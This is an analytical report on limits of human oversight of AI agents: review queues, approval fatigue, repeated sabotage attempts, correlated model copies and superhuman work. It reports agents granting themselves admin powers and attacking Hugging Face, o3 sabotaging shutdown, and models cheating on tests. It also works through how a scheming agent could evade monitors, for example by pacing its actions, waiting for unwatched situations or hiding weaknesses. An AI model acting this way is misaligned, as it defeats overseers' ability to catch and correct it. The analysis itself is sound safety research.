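Defenders can use AI to respond faster, as Hugging Face did, but its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused much of the work. The records it needed to analyse were full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A lawsuit is slower still and can't interrupt an agent, though it may make a developer more careful next time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks on 16 November, four months after the breach.

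### Where speed matters little

Speed matters much less if people can undo the harm. After the breach, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and rebuilt the affected systems. If the agents had created 2,200 accounts, the main difference would have been more work. But nobody can undo the copying of private code. Stolen passwords fall in between, because their owner can replace them but can't undo what the thief has already done with them. The rate of harm in the formula therefore includes only harm that people can't reverse with acceptable effort and expense.

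Some plans also contain steps that more computing can't speed up. For example, a plan might need 40 hours of work at a computer and then a two-week wait for a delivery, which would take a person 376 hours in total. An agent that works 100 times as fast would do the computer work in 24 minutes, but the plan would still take more than 336 hours, a saving of about 11 per cent. The same applies if the agent has to wait for a bank to open an account or for a committee to meet. The two-week wait gives overseers time to notice something, so the agent's ability to stay hidden matters again. The human-level threshold is better justified for harms of this kind, which include many physical ones, than for harms that an agent can complete entirely on computers.

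Acting fast can also give an agent away. The agents' heavy activity caused the outage on 4 July, and Knight's staff could hardly miss several billion dollars of unexpected positions. An agent that wanted to avoid notice could take its visible actions at a human pace and use its speed only for thinking. It would give up the advantage of acting before people can react, but it would still think faster than they do. Overseers who watch for bursts of activity would need another way to catch it.

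Finally, speed does not help an agent when a person must approve the action first. This protection works only while the agent cannot remove the approval step, and the agents at OpenAI gave themselves administrator powers more than once. The person must also check each request properly, which gets harder as the agent produces more of them.

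## What happens when agents produce more than people can review?

Ordinary oversight depends on people reading each other's work. An organisation's review capacity is the amount of work its overseers can check properly in a given time. When agents produce more than that, the overseers must either fall behind or check less thoroughly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a failure in which oversight saturates faster than humans can intervene.

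### The review queue

Suppose a company's agents submit 400 changes to its software every day, and its ten reviewers can each check 20 a day properly. Together the reviewers can check 200, half of what the agents submit. The company can let a backlog grow, check only a sample, or spend less time on each change.

If the company lets the backlog grow, 1,000 changes will be waiting after five working days, enough to occupy all ten reviewers for another week. After 20 working days, a new change will wait about 20 more working days before anyone reads it. If the company holds changes back until someone has checked them, it can release only 200 a day and can't use half of the agents' output. If it releases them first, a harmful change could run for a month before anyone looks at it, and that month adds to the response delay.

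If the company instead checks a random half of the changes, a harmful change has a 50 per cent chance of going unread. If a proper check catches only 80 per cent of the harmful changes it covers, the overall chance of catching any particular one is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

The third option is to halve the time spent on each change. A reviewer who checks 20 changes in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each, and one who checks 40 spends 12. Whether this is better than sampling depends on how long it takes to find a problem. If most problems show up in the first few minutes, it is better to look briefly at everything. But if a reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand a change, 12-minute checks will find almost nothing, and it would be better to read half the changes properly. Carefully hidden sabotage is likely to take longer to find than careless mistakes, so shorter checks reduce how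 well a saboteur needs to hide it.

Backlogs also form before the work exceeds capacity, because changes don't arrive evenly. In the standard model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, these ten reviewers would have about 6 changes waiting on average if 180 arrived each day, and about 95 if 198 did. A company that keeps its reviewers almost fully occupied to save money will often have a backlog.

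A sensible company would review the riskiest changes first rather than sample at random. If 60 of the 400 changes affect critical systems, the reviewers can check them all properly in 24 of their 80 working hours and spend the rest on other changes. But the company has to know in advance which changes are dangerous. CrowdStrike, for example, had been cautious with new software versions but not with the data updates that caused its outage.

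### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's figures show how quickly output can outgrow review. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to list its shares, the company said that the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

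Suppose that each engineer spends as much time reading code as in 2024, and spreads that time evenly over 45 times as much of it. Then

attention per unit of code = 1/45 ≈ 2.2% of the 2024 level

Code that got an hour of reading in 2024 would now get 80 seconds. Hiring more engineers doesn't change this, because the figure is per engineer and so already accounts for the reviewing that new hires can do.

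Assuming constant reading time is probably too pessimistic, because according to the filing, Anthropic's engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. If an engineer spent one hour in eight reading code in 2024 and now spends all eight, each unit of code gets 8/45 of its former attention, or about 18 per cent. That is still a large drop, and an engineer who reads code all day has no time to direct the agents.

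It is also unclear what the extra code consists of. Montoro points out that Anthropic did not say whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a set of changes, or how much generated code goes into use without human editing. If much of it is for throwaway experiments, engineers can safely leave it unread. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave an earlier figure of eight times as much code per engineer as in 2024. If the two figures measure the same thing, output rose more than fivefold between them.

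Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes human review as a bottleneck and reports that customers say many changes are skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic now runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every change, and the share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent. The increase suggests that people were missing a lot, though they didn't necessarily ignore the other 84 per cent, because many changes need no comment.

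Automated review leaves people fewer changes to check if they trust it enough to skip what it clears. If it clears 300 of the 400 daily changes, ten reviewers can easily check the remaining 100. For the other 300, an agent only has to get past another AI system, and the record of human employees getting past human colleagues is of little use in estimating how much stealth that takes.

### What developers check and skip

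In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All but one of the 17 used agents several times a week.

The developers put most of their effort into the time before and after an agent worked. Beforehand, they wrote instructions, set limits, and agreed a plan with the agent. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often using one of four shortcuts:

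- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

These shortcuts save time when an agent is honest, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They protect much less well against a scheming agent, because the agent helps write the plan, writes the summary, and often writes the tests. A reviewer who relies on this material is like the control staff at Société Générale, who asked Kerviel for explanations but did not verify them.

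Several developers were still strict when an agent worked on an existing system, where a mistake could affect many other parts. One read and approved every line, and another reviewed the agent's code "more stringently than if it was a person" who had written it. They relaxed for prototypes and demonstrations, which is a reasonable way to use limited time. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had less to miss when they weren't watching. Not watching is riskier when an agent works alone for hours.

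Two of the difficulties they described lengthen the queue. They found agents' code harder to understand than their own, so each check took longer. They also felt they had to reread everything after the agent fixed a problem, in case it had changed something else. Suppose that in the example a proper check takes 30 minutes instead of 24, and half of the 400 changes come back once for a second reading. The reviewers can now do 160 checks a day but need to do 600. They have time for about a quarter of the work instead of half, even though the agents submit the same number of changes.

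### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve something harmful, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it in the developers who trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects, but their interviews can't show how often it leads to mistakes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared three arrangements: approving each action, leaving the review to an AI model, and writing rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than either alternative. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was working. So a human approval step can fail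 even when somebody uses it, though the participants may have been tired or confused as well as too trusting.

Approval fatigue occurs when people face so many requests that they stop reading them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review the code that agents write and how they approve the actions that agents take while working. Checking actions matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

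Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more requests, but knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make them careful. The 61 per cent figure probably exaggerates the danger, since some actions, such as reading a harmless file, don't need a close look. It also doesn't establish that fatigue was the cause.

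*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides more direct evidence of fatigue. It analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that handle people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user had no good basis for a decision.

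The central claim of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) is that asking a person to review more actions can make oversight worse. The paper contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a selective system refers 80 per cent of harmful actions to a fresh reviewer, who rejects 90 per cent of them. Together they stop 72 per cent of harmful actions. If the system refers every action instead, and the exhausted reviewer rejects only 30 per cent of the harmful ones, they stop only 30 per cent. The result depends on how quickly people tire and how well the system chooses what to refer.

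People who stop approving individual actions may still be paying attention. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both allowed automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced a tedious check with a more useful one. Interrupting helps only with problems they can notice while the agent is working.

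The third problem, loss of skill, could affect even reviewers who are neither tired nor too trusting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. An overseer has to understand what an agent is doing, stay alert, and know enough to recognise a mistake, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens all of these abilities. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models on people's feedback and careless approvals could influence how later models behave.

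The evidence that relying on AI erodes reviewers' skills is thinner than the evidence for approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents completed their initial task better but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who write essays with AI have less connectivity between parts of the brain, but writing essays is very different from reviewing code. Neither result concerns professional reviewers who lost a skill they once had. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify how much worse it makes a code reviewer.

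Hiring more reviewers would reduce fatigue, since each would have fewer requests to answer, but it would do little about automation bias. New recruits may also never have learned to program without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building in pauses that make people think, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and helping them keep up their skills. These measures take time, so a company that adopts them will complete fewer checks each day, although each check should be more useful.

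### Weaker scrutiny and ordinary stealth

Google DeepMind compares agents with employees whose colleagues had time to review their work. Suppose only the most skilled humans can hide sabotage from a 24-minute check, but an average programmer can hide it from a 12-minute one. A developer tests an agent, finds it about as stealthy as the average programmer, and concludes that it is well below the threshold. If reviewers have since halved the time they spend on each change, from 24 minutes to 12, the agent can now hide sabotage from them. Its stealth hasn't improved, so repeating the test would not reveal the problem.

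Some evidence suggests that AI-written work already gets less scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which changes people wrote with AI went into software projects faster than changes written only by people, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This doesn't prove carelessness, because the AI-assisted changes might have been simpler, or the people who submitted them might have checked them first.

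The threshold could fail even if a developer oversees its agents exactly as well as its staff. If changes from people and agents go into the same queue, overworked reviewers will skim both. Agents would still get at least as much oversight as employees, as the argument assumes. But the argument also assumes that oversight stops all but the most skilled humans, and that assumption comes from a time when people wrote most of the work and reviewers had fewer changes to read. The argument holds only if agents get at least as much scrutiny as employees did then.

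Google DeepMind's researchers recognised part of this problem when they noted that default oversight may be weaker for AI systems than for people, especially if the systems submit large volumes of code for human review. Barrett and colleagues add that review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast as output. They suggest that the developer supply evidence of how reviewers perform in realistic conditions, including how tired they get, how long approvals take, and whether they have enough context to tell scheming from normal behaviour.

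Even cursory review offers some protection against plans that need many steps. Suppose a scheme needs 20 separate changes, and a reviewer has only a 10 per cent chance of questioning each one. If those chances are independent, the whole scheme has about a 12 per cent chance of getting through unquestioned. A single harmful change would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through.

### Commercial pressure

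An organisation could hire more reviewers or slow its agents down, but hiring costs money and slowing the agents reduces output. In the example, properly reviewing every change would take ten more people. With growth like Anthropic's, extra human review would not keep up. An engineer who spent one hour in eight reading code in 2024 could read at most eight times as much at the same pace, even by doing nothing else all day. A company that insisted on the 2024 standard of human review would have to give up most of a 45-fold increase in output.

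Competition can give a company a strong reason not to let human reading speed set the pace of its work. Anthropic's S-1 filing describes a plan to "close the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Google DeepMind's researchers had also listed economic incentives as a reason a developer might not oversee agents as strongly as the argument assumes. Barrett and colleagues expect companies to give agents more autonomy and relax approval steps for the sake of speed. They criticise the safety case for acknowledging this pressure without offering any organisational commitment to resist it. Among other measures, they suggest limiting the claim to a specific setting with specific oversight. A company could still drop those checks,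 but the safety case would then no longer apply.

There is some pressure in the other direction. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, more than half the answers called for limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it. Anthropic also sells its automated review to other companies and describes it as more thorough and more expensive than its earlier tool, so there is evidently a market for better checking. But customers mostly pay to catch bugs they already know cost them money. They have less reason to pay for protection against sabotage by an agent, which most have never experienced.

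## Do more chances to cause harm reduce the stealth an agent needs?

Google DeepMind's researchers accepted that agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people, and so may need less stealth. An agent can gain opportunities by making more attempts, running as more copies, getting access to more systems, or taking on a larger share of an organisation's critical work. Overloaded reviewers make each attempt easier, but all four would matter even if people checked every piece of work as carefully as before.

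### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at sabotage succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, and that overseers catch it with probability *d*. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the agent can try again. If a catch ends the attempts, the chance that the agent succeeds on exactly the third try is (1 − *s* − *d*)² × *s*, because the first two tries must both have failed quietly. Adding up these chances over *n* attempts gives

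P(success within *n* attempts) = *s* / (*s* + *d*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *d*)ⁿ]

As *n* grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the chance of success over unlimited attempts is *s* / (*s* + *d*). The results for *s* = 1% and *d* = 5% are:

| Number of attempts | If a catch ends the attempts | If overseers dismiss every catch as an ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 9.6% |
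| 100 | 16.6% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 16.7% | 100% |

An agent with only one attempt would need a success rate of about 17 per cent to do as well as this agent does with unlimited attempts. A threshold that a developer sets for a single attempt is therefore too high for an agent that can keep trying.

But poor stealth also makes an agent easier to catch. If overseers catch a clumsy agent on half of its attempts and it succeeds on 1 per cent, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is only about 2 per cent, even with unlimited attempts. Extra attempts help most when failures look harmless. An agent might achieve this without being an expert deceiver if it tries only sabotage that resembles a common mistake.

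The last column of the table is an extreme case, but the danger rises sharply even if overseers don't dismiss every catch. If they recognise one catch in five as sabotage and treat the others as bugs, the chance of success over unlimited attempts rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Société Générale's staff closed one alert after another about Kerviel's trades, so they hardly ever caught him if a catch counts only when it is recognised as wrongdoing. Agents make plenty of honest mistakes, so a reviewer who finds a harmful change has good reason to fix it and move on.

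Tests can easily miss a success rate this low. If an agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a developer who runs 100 trials has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no successes.

The arithmetic treats attempts as independent, which probably exaggerates the value of repetition. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem for people whom an automated system has turned down for a loan or a job. If other lenders or employers rely on similar models, applying elsewhere helps much less than it would if the models' errors were independent. An agent's average success rate might likewise be 1 per cent because one organisation in a hundred has a gap that always lets it through and the rest have none. A hundred attempts at a single organisation would then have a 1 per cent chance of success, not 63 per cent. The agent would do better to vary its methods than to repeat one that has failed.

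### Situations that nobody is watching

Average success rates can also make an agent look less dangerous than it is. Suppose a random act of sabotage has a 0.2 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each of two companies. At the first, the chance is the same in every situation. At the second, overseers catch everything in 99.8 per cent of situations and watch nothing in the rest. An agent that acts at random is equally likely to be caught at either company, but one that can recognise an unwatched situation can wait for it at the second and act without being caught.

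If the agent meets 1,000 situations, the chance that at least one is unwatched is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

An employee who had only 50 opportunities would have about a 10 per cent chance. The agent doesn't need to be better than the employee at hiding from someone who is looking.

The agent does need to know when nobody is looking, which takes a lot of situational awareness. Suppose it recognises every unwatched situation but mistakes 1 per cent of watched ones for unwatched. Among 1,000 situations, it will find on average 2 real opportunities and 10 false ones. If it acts on the first that looks safe, it has about a 17 per cent chance of being right. To get even odds, it would have to mistake only about one in 500 watched situations for unwatched. Overseers can make this harder by planting situations that only appear unwatched. If they added 20 convincing decoys, even an agent that made no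 other mistakes would choose correctly only about 9 per cent of the time.

Most unwatched situations are useless to a saboteur. If only one in 100 of them offers a way to cause severe harm, the chance of meeting a situation that is both unwatched and useful among 1,000 situations drops to about 2 per cent. But for an agent that handles 100,000 situations, the chance rises back to 86 per cent, and a widely used model could reach that number of situations quickly. Its copies wouldn't have to communicate, since each could follow the same rule of behaving well unless it was sure that nobody was watching.

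### How rare behaviour grows with use

Developers face this problem whenever they test for rare behaviour, because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and people then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to predict from a small test what will happen at a larger scale.

For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether one answer did. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* queries is

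1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance on each of a million queries has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once. In practice, the probability varies widely between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few worst. Jones and colleagues extended the trend among the ten queries with the highest probabilities. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they could use the rise from the worst 1 per cent to the worst 0.1 per cent to forecast the probability for the worst 0.001 per cent, where about one query is expected in every 100,000. The trend is close to a straight line when −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability of the behaviour, is plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.

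In one set of experiments, researchers gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or move its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or other important information elsewhere. They used 100,000 versions of the model's instructions, written for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how often the instructions would lead the model to choose such an answer, using only tests in which no version had done so. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

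A factor of 11 is still a large error, though it could be small enough for a developer to tell whether to expect a behaviour once a year or once a day. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had started with, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does with real tools. They also assumed that queries in deployment would resemble those in the test, an assumption that would fail if a scheming agent behaved differently whenever it suspected a test. The method predicts how often a model will choose a harmful action, but not how many of those actions overseers would miss.

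### Copies that fail together

A company with 10,000 employees might have one or two who would sabotage it, and they would be working among thousands who wouldn't. If the company instead runs 10,000 copies of a misaligned model, all of them may share the same goal. Tips uncover more employee fraud than any other method, but copies with the same goal may have no reason to report each other.

Copies have the same weights, so they tend to respond to the same input in the same way. Their behavior still varies, because they get different instructions and their answers involve some randomness. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, many of the agents that used the message board did not join the attack. But copies are far more alike than the members of any human workforce.

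Suppose 100 copies of an agent each make one attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and almost no chance that 50 do. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the chance of any success falls to 1 per cent, but in that case all 100 succeed. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Correlation therefore makes harm that needs only one success less likely, and harm that needs many at once much more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a related warning that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

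Correlation also weakens oversight when one AI system checks another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs, so adding more of them may not make a system more reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents sorted cases by urgency and made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The agents agreed with each other in 57 per cent of the errors, so calling in a person only when they disagreed would have missed most of the mistakes. If two reviewing agents each missed 10 per cent of sabotage, together they would miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 3.5 per cent if joint errors were more common by the same factor as in the study.

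Using different models should help, though perhaps less than a company would hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write versions of the same program separately, and found that the versions failed together more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who also found many shared failures among 48 versions written by five coding agents with 23 models. The same paper cites evidence that, for many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that auditors should measure how similarly the models behave. All this evidence is about unintentional errors. Two models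 that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share a hidden goal, but a reviewing agent can still overlook another agent's sabotage by mistake.

### One catch can expose every copy

Each attempt also gives overseers a chance to catch the agent, and because its copies share the same weights, a developer that catches one can withdraw them all. The developer can also search the other copies' records for the same trick and undo harmful changes that have not yet taken effect.

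Suppose ten copies can each make unlimited attempts, again with *s* = 1% and *d* = 5%. If catching one copy stops only that copy, each has a 17 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. If catching one copy stops all ten, the chance that any succeeds is 17 per cent, and adding more copies only brings the outcome sooner.

The risk of a catch weighs more heavily still when the harm takes several successes. The chance of getting *k* successes before the first catch is

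[*s* / (*s* + *d*)]ᵏ

which is 17 per cent for one success, 2.8 per cent for two and about 0.5 per cent for three. A catch that stops every copy therefore offers much better protection against a long scheme than against a single harmful change, even if the agents have unlimited chances.

An agent that cares about its later chances would be selective. Let *w* be its chance of eventually succeeding if it passes up the present opportunity. If it tries now, its chance is *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*) × *w*, which is better than *w* only when

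*s* / (*s* + *d*) > *w*

With the figures above, the agent should wait if it expects a better than 17 per cent chance later. An agent with many future opportunities might therefore behave well for a long time. That delays the harm but makes a clean record poor evidence of safety, because an agent incapable of sabotage would produce the same record.

This reasoning assumes that a copy cares whether its actions expose the others. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that an agent's goals might refer only to itself. Each copy would then see the others as separate agents and not care whether they succeeded. Such a copy might act on a poor opportunity that copies with a common goal would pass up, so overseers would probably catch the model earlier.

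The evidence on whether models care about their copies is slight. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and the researchers also tried telling it that the computer held its only copy. According to the paper, these results suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But a model could respond to such changes in wording without any stable concern for itself or its copies.

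The protection also depends on what people do after they catch an agent. OpenAI's staff, for example, let their test continue after the June alert. Withdrawing a model that does much of a company's work would be expensive, so managers will be tempted to blame the first incident on a bug. If they do, the last column of the table applies again.

### Many narrow permissions

Organisations often split a sensitive job between people. One clerk might add suppliers to the payment system while another approves their invoices, so that a thief would have to recruit an accomplice. If copies of the same misaligned model do both jobs, they may already share a goal, so neither would have to risk approaching the other.

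Checking each permission separately doesn't solve this, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and 40 make 780. If 1 per cent of pairs are dangerous, a set of ten permissions has about a one-in-three chance of containing a dangerous pair, while a set of 40 contains about eight on average. A security team could approve 40 reasonable requests one at a time without checking any of the pairs.

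Barrett and colleagues point out that when agents pass work to one another, a series of harmless-looking steps can become harmful. An agent also may not need to trick anyone into giving it access, because it may start with a powerful account, find a leaked password, or have tools with more access than its task requires. The reviewers complained that the safety case didn't specify how many copies would run or what they could access, which makes this risk hard to assess.

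Copies can combine their access only if information or work passes between them. Separate permissions are much safer when each copy starts with no memory of the others and cannot leave them messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face improvised a message board, which suggests that organisations should not be quick to assume that copies have no way to communicate. Even without messages, one copy can change a shared system in a way that gives access to another copy that later finds the change.

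### A larger share of critical work

The opportunities discussed so far could arise in any kind of work, but they are more dangerous when other people and systems depend on that work. At AI companies, agents' share of such work is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

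Suppose that ten of a company's projects would each give their leader an opportunity to cause severe harm, and the company assigns projects at random. If an AI model leads 1 per cent of all projects, the chance that it leads at least one of the ten is about 10 per cent. If it leads 26 per cent, the chance rises to about 95 per cent, even though the model is no stealthier.

The chance that the model leads both a project and the separate check on it rises even faster. If leads are assigned at random, it grows from one in 10,000 (1 per cent of 1 per cent) to about one in 15 (26 per cent of 26 per cent).

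Real companies don't assign work at random. They could keep the most dangerous projects for people, in which case agents' overall share of projects would overstate the risk, or they could give agents those projects first because they are the most urgent. An agent leading a project under supervision also has less freedom than one working unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, for increasingly complex tasks. People there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. An agent could influence those decisions by reporting misleading results, but that would take some stealth.

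Agents have a more direct opportunity when they help to build the tests, monitors and access controls that will apply to later models. Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could gradually weaken these safeguards during routine work, leaving gaps for a more capable successor to exploit months or years later. They judge that stealth would help but would generally not be necessary, because people could hardly monitor so many changes reliably. They rate the plausibility of such routes as low to moderate but rising. Targeted sabotage of this kind would still probably require situational awareness, since the model would have to work out which of its tasks affected the oversight of its successors.

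## What if overseers cannot understand the agent's work?

Google DeepMind's researchers listed another doubt about their safety case, that a model with superhuman ability in a field such as coding or cybersecurity might cause harm without triggering oversight. Speed and repeated attempts help an agent evade oversight because people look too late or miss some of its many actions. Superhuman ability could help it even if people examine all of its work in time, because they may not recognise the harm.

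Suppose a bank asks an agent to design a new way of encrypting payments. The agent chooses a design with a mathematical weakness that it knows about but no human cryptographer has discovered. The bank's experts study the design for six months and approve it. The agent has only withheld what it knows about the weakness, without hiding a file, altering a log or entering a system it shouldn't.

The chance that overseers catch a harmful piece of work is

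P(caught) = P(someone examines it in time) × P(they recognise the harm, given that they examine it)

Hiring more reviewers and answering alerts faster both raise the chance that someone examines the work in time, but they make little difference if that person has almost no chance of recognising the harm.

Keeping quiet about the weakness takes a little stealth, but less than a human saboteur usually needs, because the agent only has to say nothing to people who don't know what to ask, while the saboteur has to deceive colleagues who understand the work. Google DeepMind's stealth challenges would not measure that advantage. In one challenge, a model had to make its user miss a meeting, a harm that would be obvious to anyone who noticed it. Lowering the stealth threshold would also do little to solve this problem, because an agent that needs almost no stealth could fall below nearly any threshold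 and still cause harm.

The bank could refuse any design that its experts can't fully explain, but it would then lose much of the benefit of an agent that knows more than they do. The rule also fails if the experts wrongly believe they understand the design. Asking the agent to justify each choice may work better, since a deceptive agent would have to keep up a misleading account for six months, which takes real skill. But people don't always ask, as with the developers who trusted their agents on unfamiliar subjects.

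### Three ways to check an agent's work

An overseer can sometimes check an agent's work without understanding how the agent did it. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, however clever whoever found them was. Some of the work that agents do is this easy to check, but some is much harder.

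| Kind of check | Example | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tool | A proof in Lean | Every step follows from the rules | The theorem may not be the one people wanted |
| Results | A working attack on a cipher | The attack works | Anything else the work does |
| Expert judgement | A research plan | Experts find it convincing | Whatever the experts don't know |

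Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Once Lean accepts a proof, people don't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid. They still need to confirm that the statement proved is the one they meant, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that Lean works properly. These checks don't get harder when a far more capable model writes the proof, so superhuman mathematics can still be easy to oversee.

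Harmful work rarely takes the form of a theorem, though. Developers can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone first has to think of the possible harms and write a specification that rules them out. A payment program could meet a specification that requires it to transfer the right amount and still copy the customer's password.

Overseers can use results to check whether something can be done, since an attack on a cipher, for example, either recovers the secret or fails. Results are a poor check on whether something is harmless, because nobody can test every situation. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a backdoor, as XZ Utils did. Some results also arrive too late. A treatment that harms patients only after ten years will look safe for the first nine.

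An agent may also fake success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Overseers who judge an agent by its results therefore need a scorer that the agent can't influence.

Expert judgement is the only check left for work such as a research plan, a security policy, or advice on whether to release a model. Overseers can find only the problems they know enough to recognise, so superhuman work of this kind is the hardest to oversee. Most large projects include all three kinds of work. An agent designing a cipher might supply a Lean proof of one property, measurements of its speed, and an argument that the whole design is secure. The agent could hide a harmful choice most easily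 in the argument, however good the other two checks are.

### Weaknesses that experts had missed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to verify who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that this took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

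Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or by a factor of about 18 quintillion.

The attack was easy to oversee, and HAWK's designers needed only a day to act on it once the model had found it. The scheme itself was harder to oversee, because experts had studied it for two years without finding the weakness. Nobody suggests that the designers put the weakness there on purpose, and HAWK was not yet in use. But if an AI agent had designed HAWK and known about the weakness, the same two years of review would probably have missed it.

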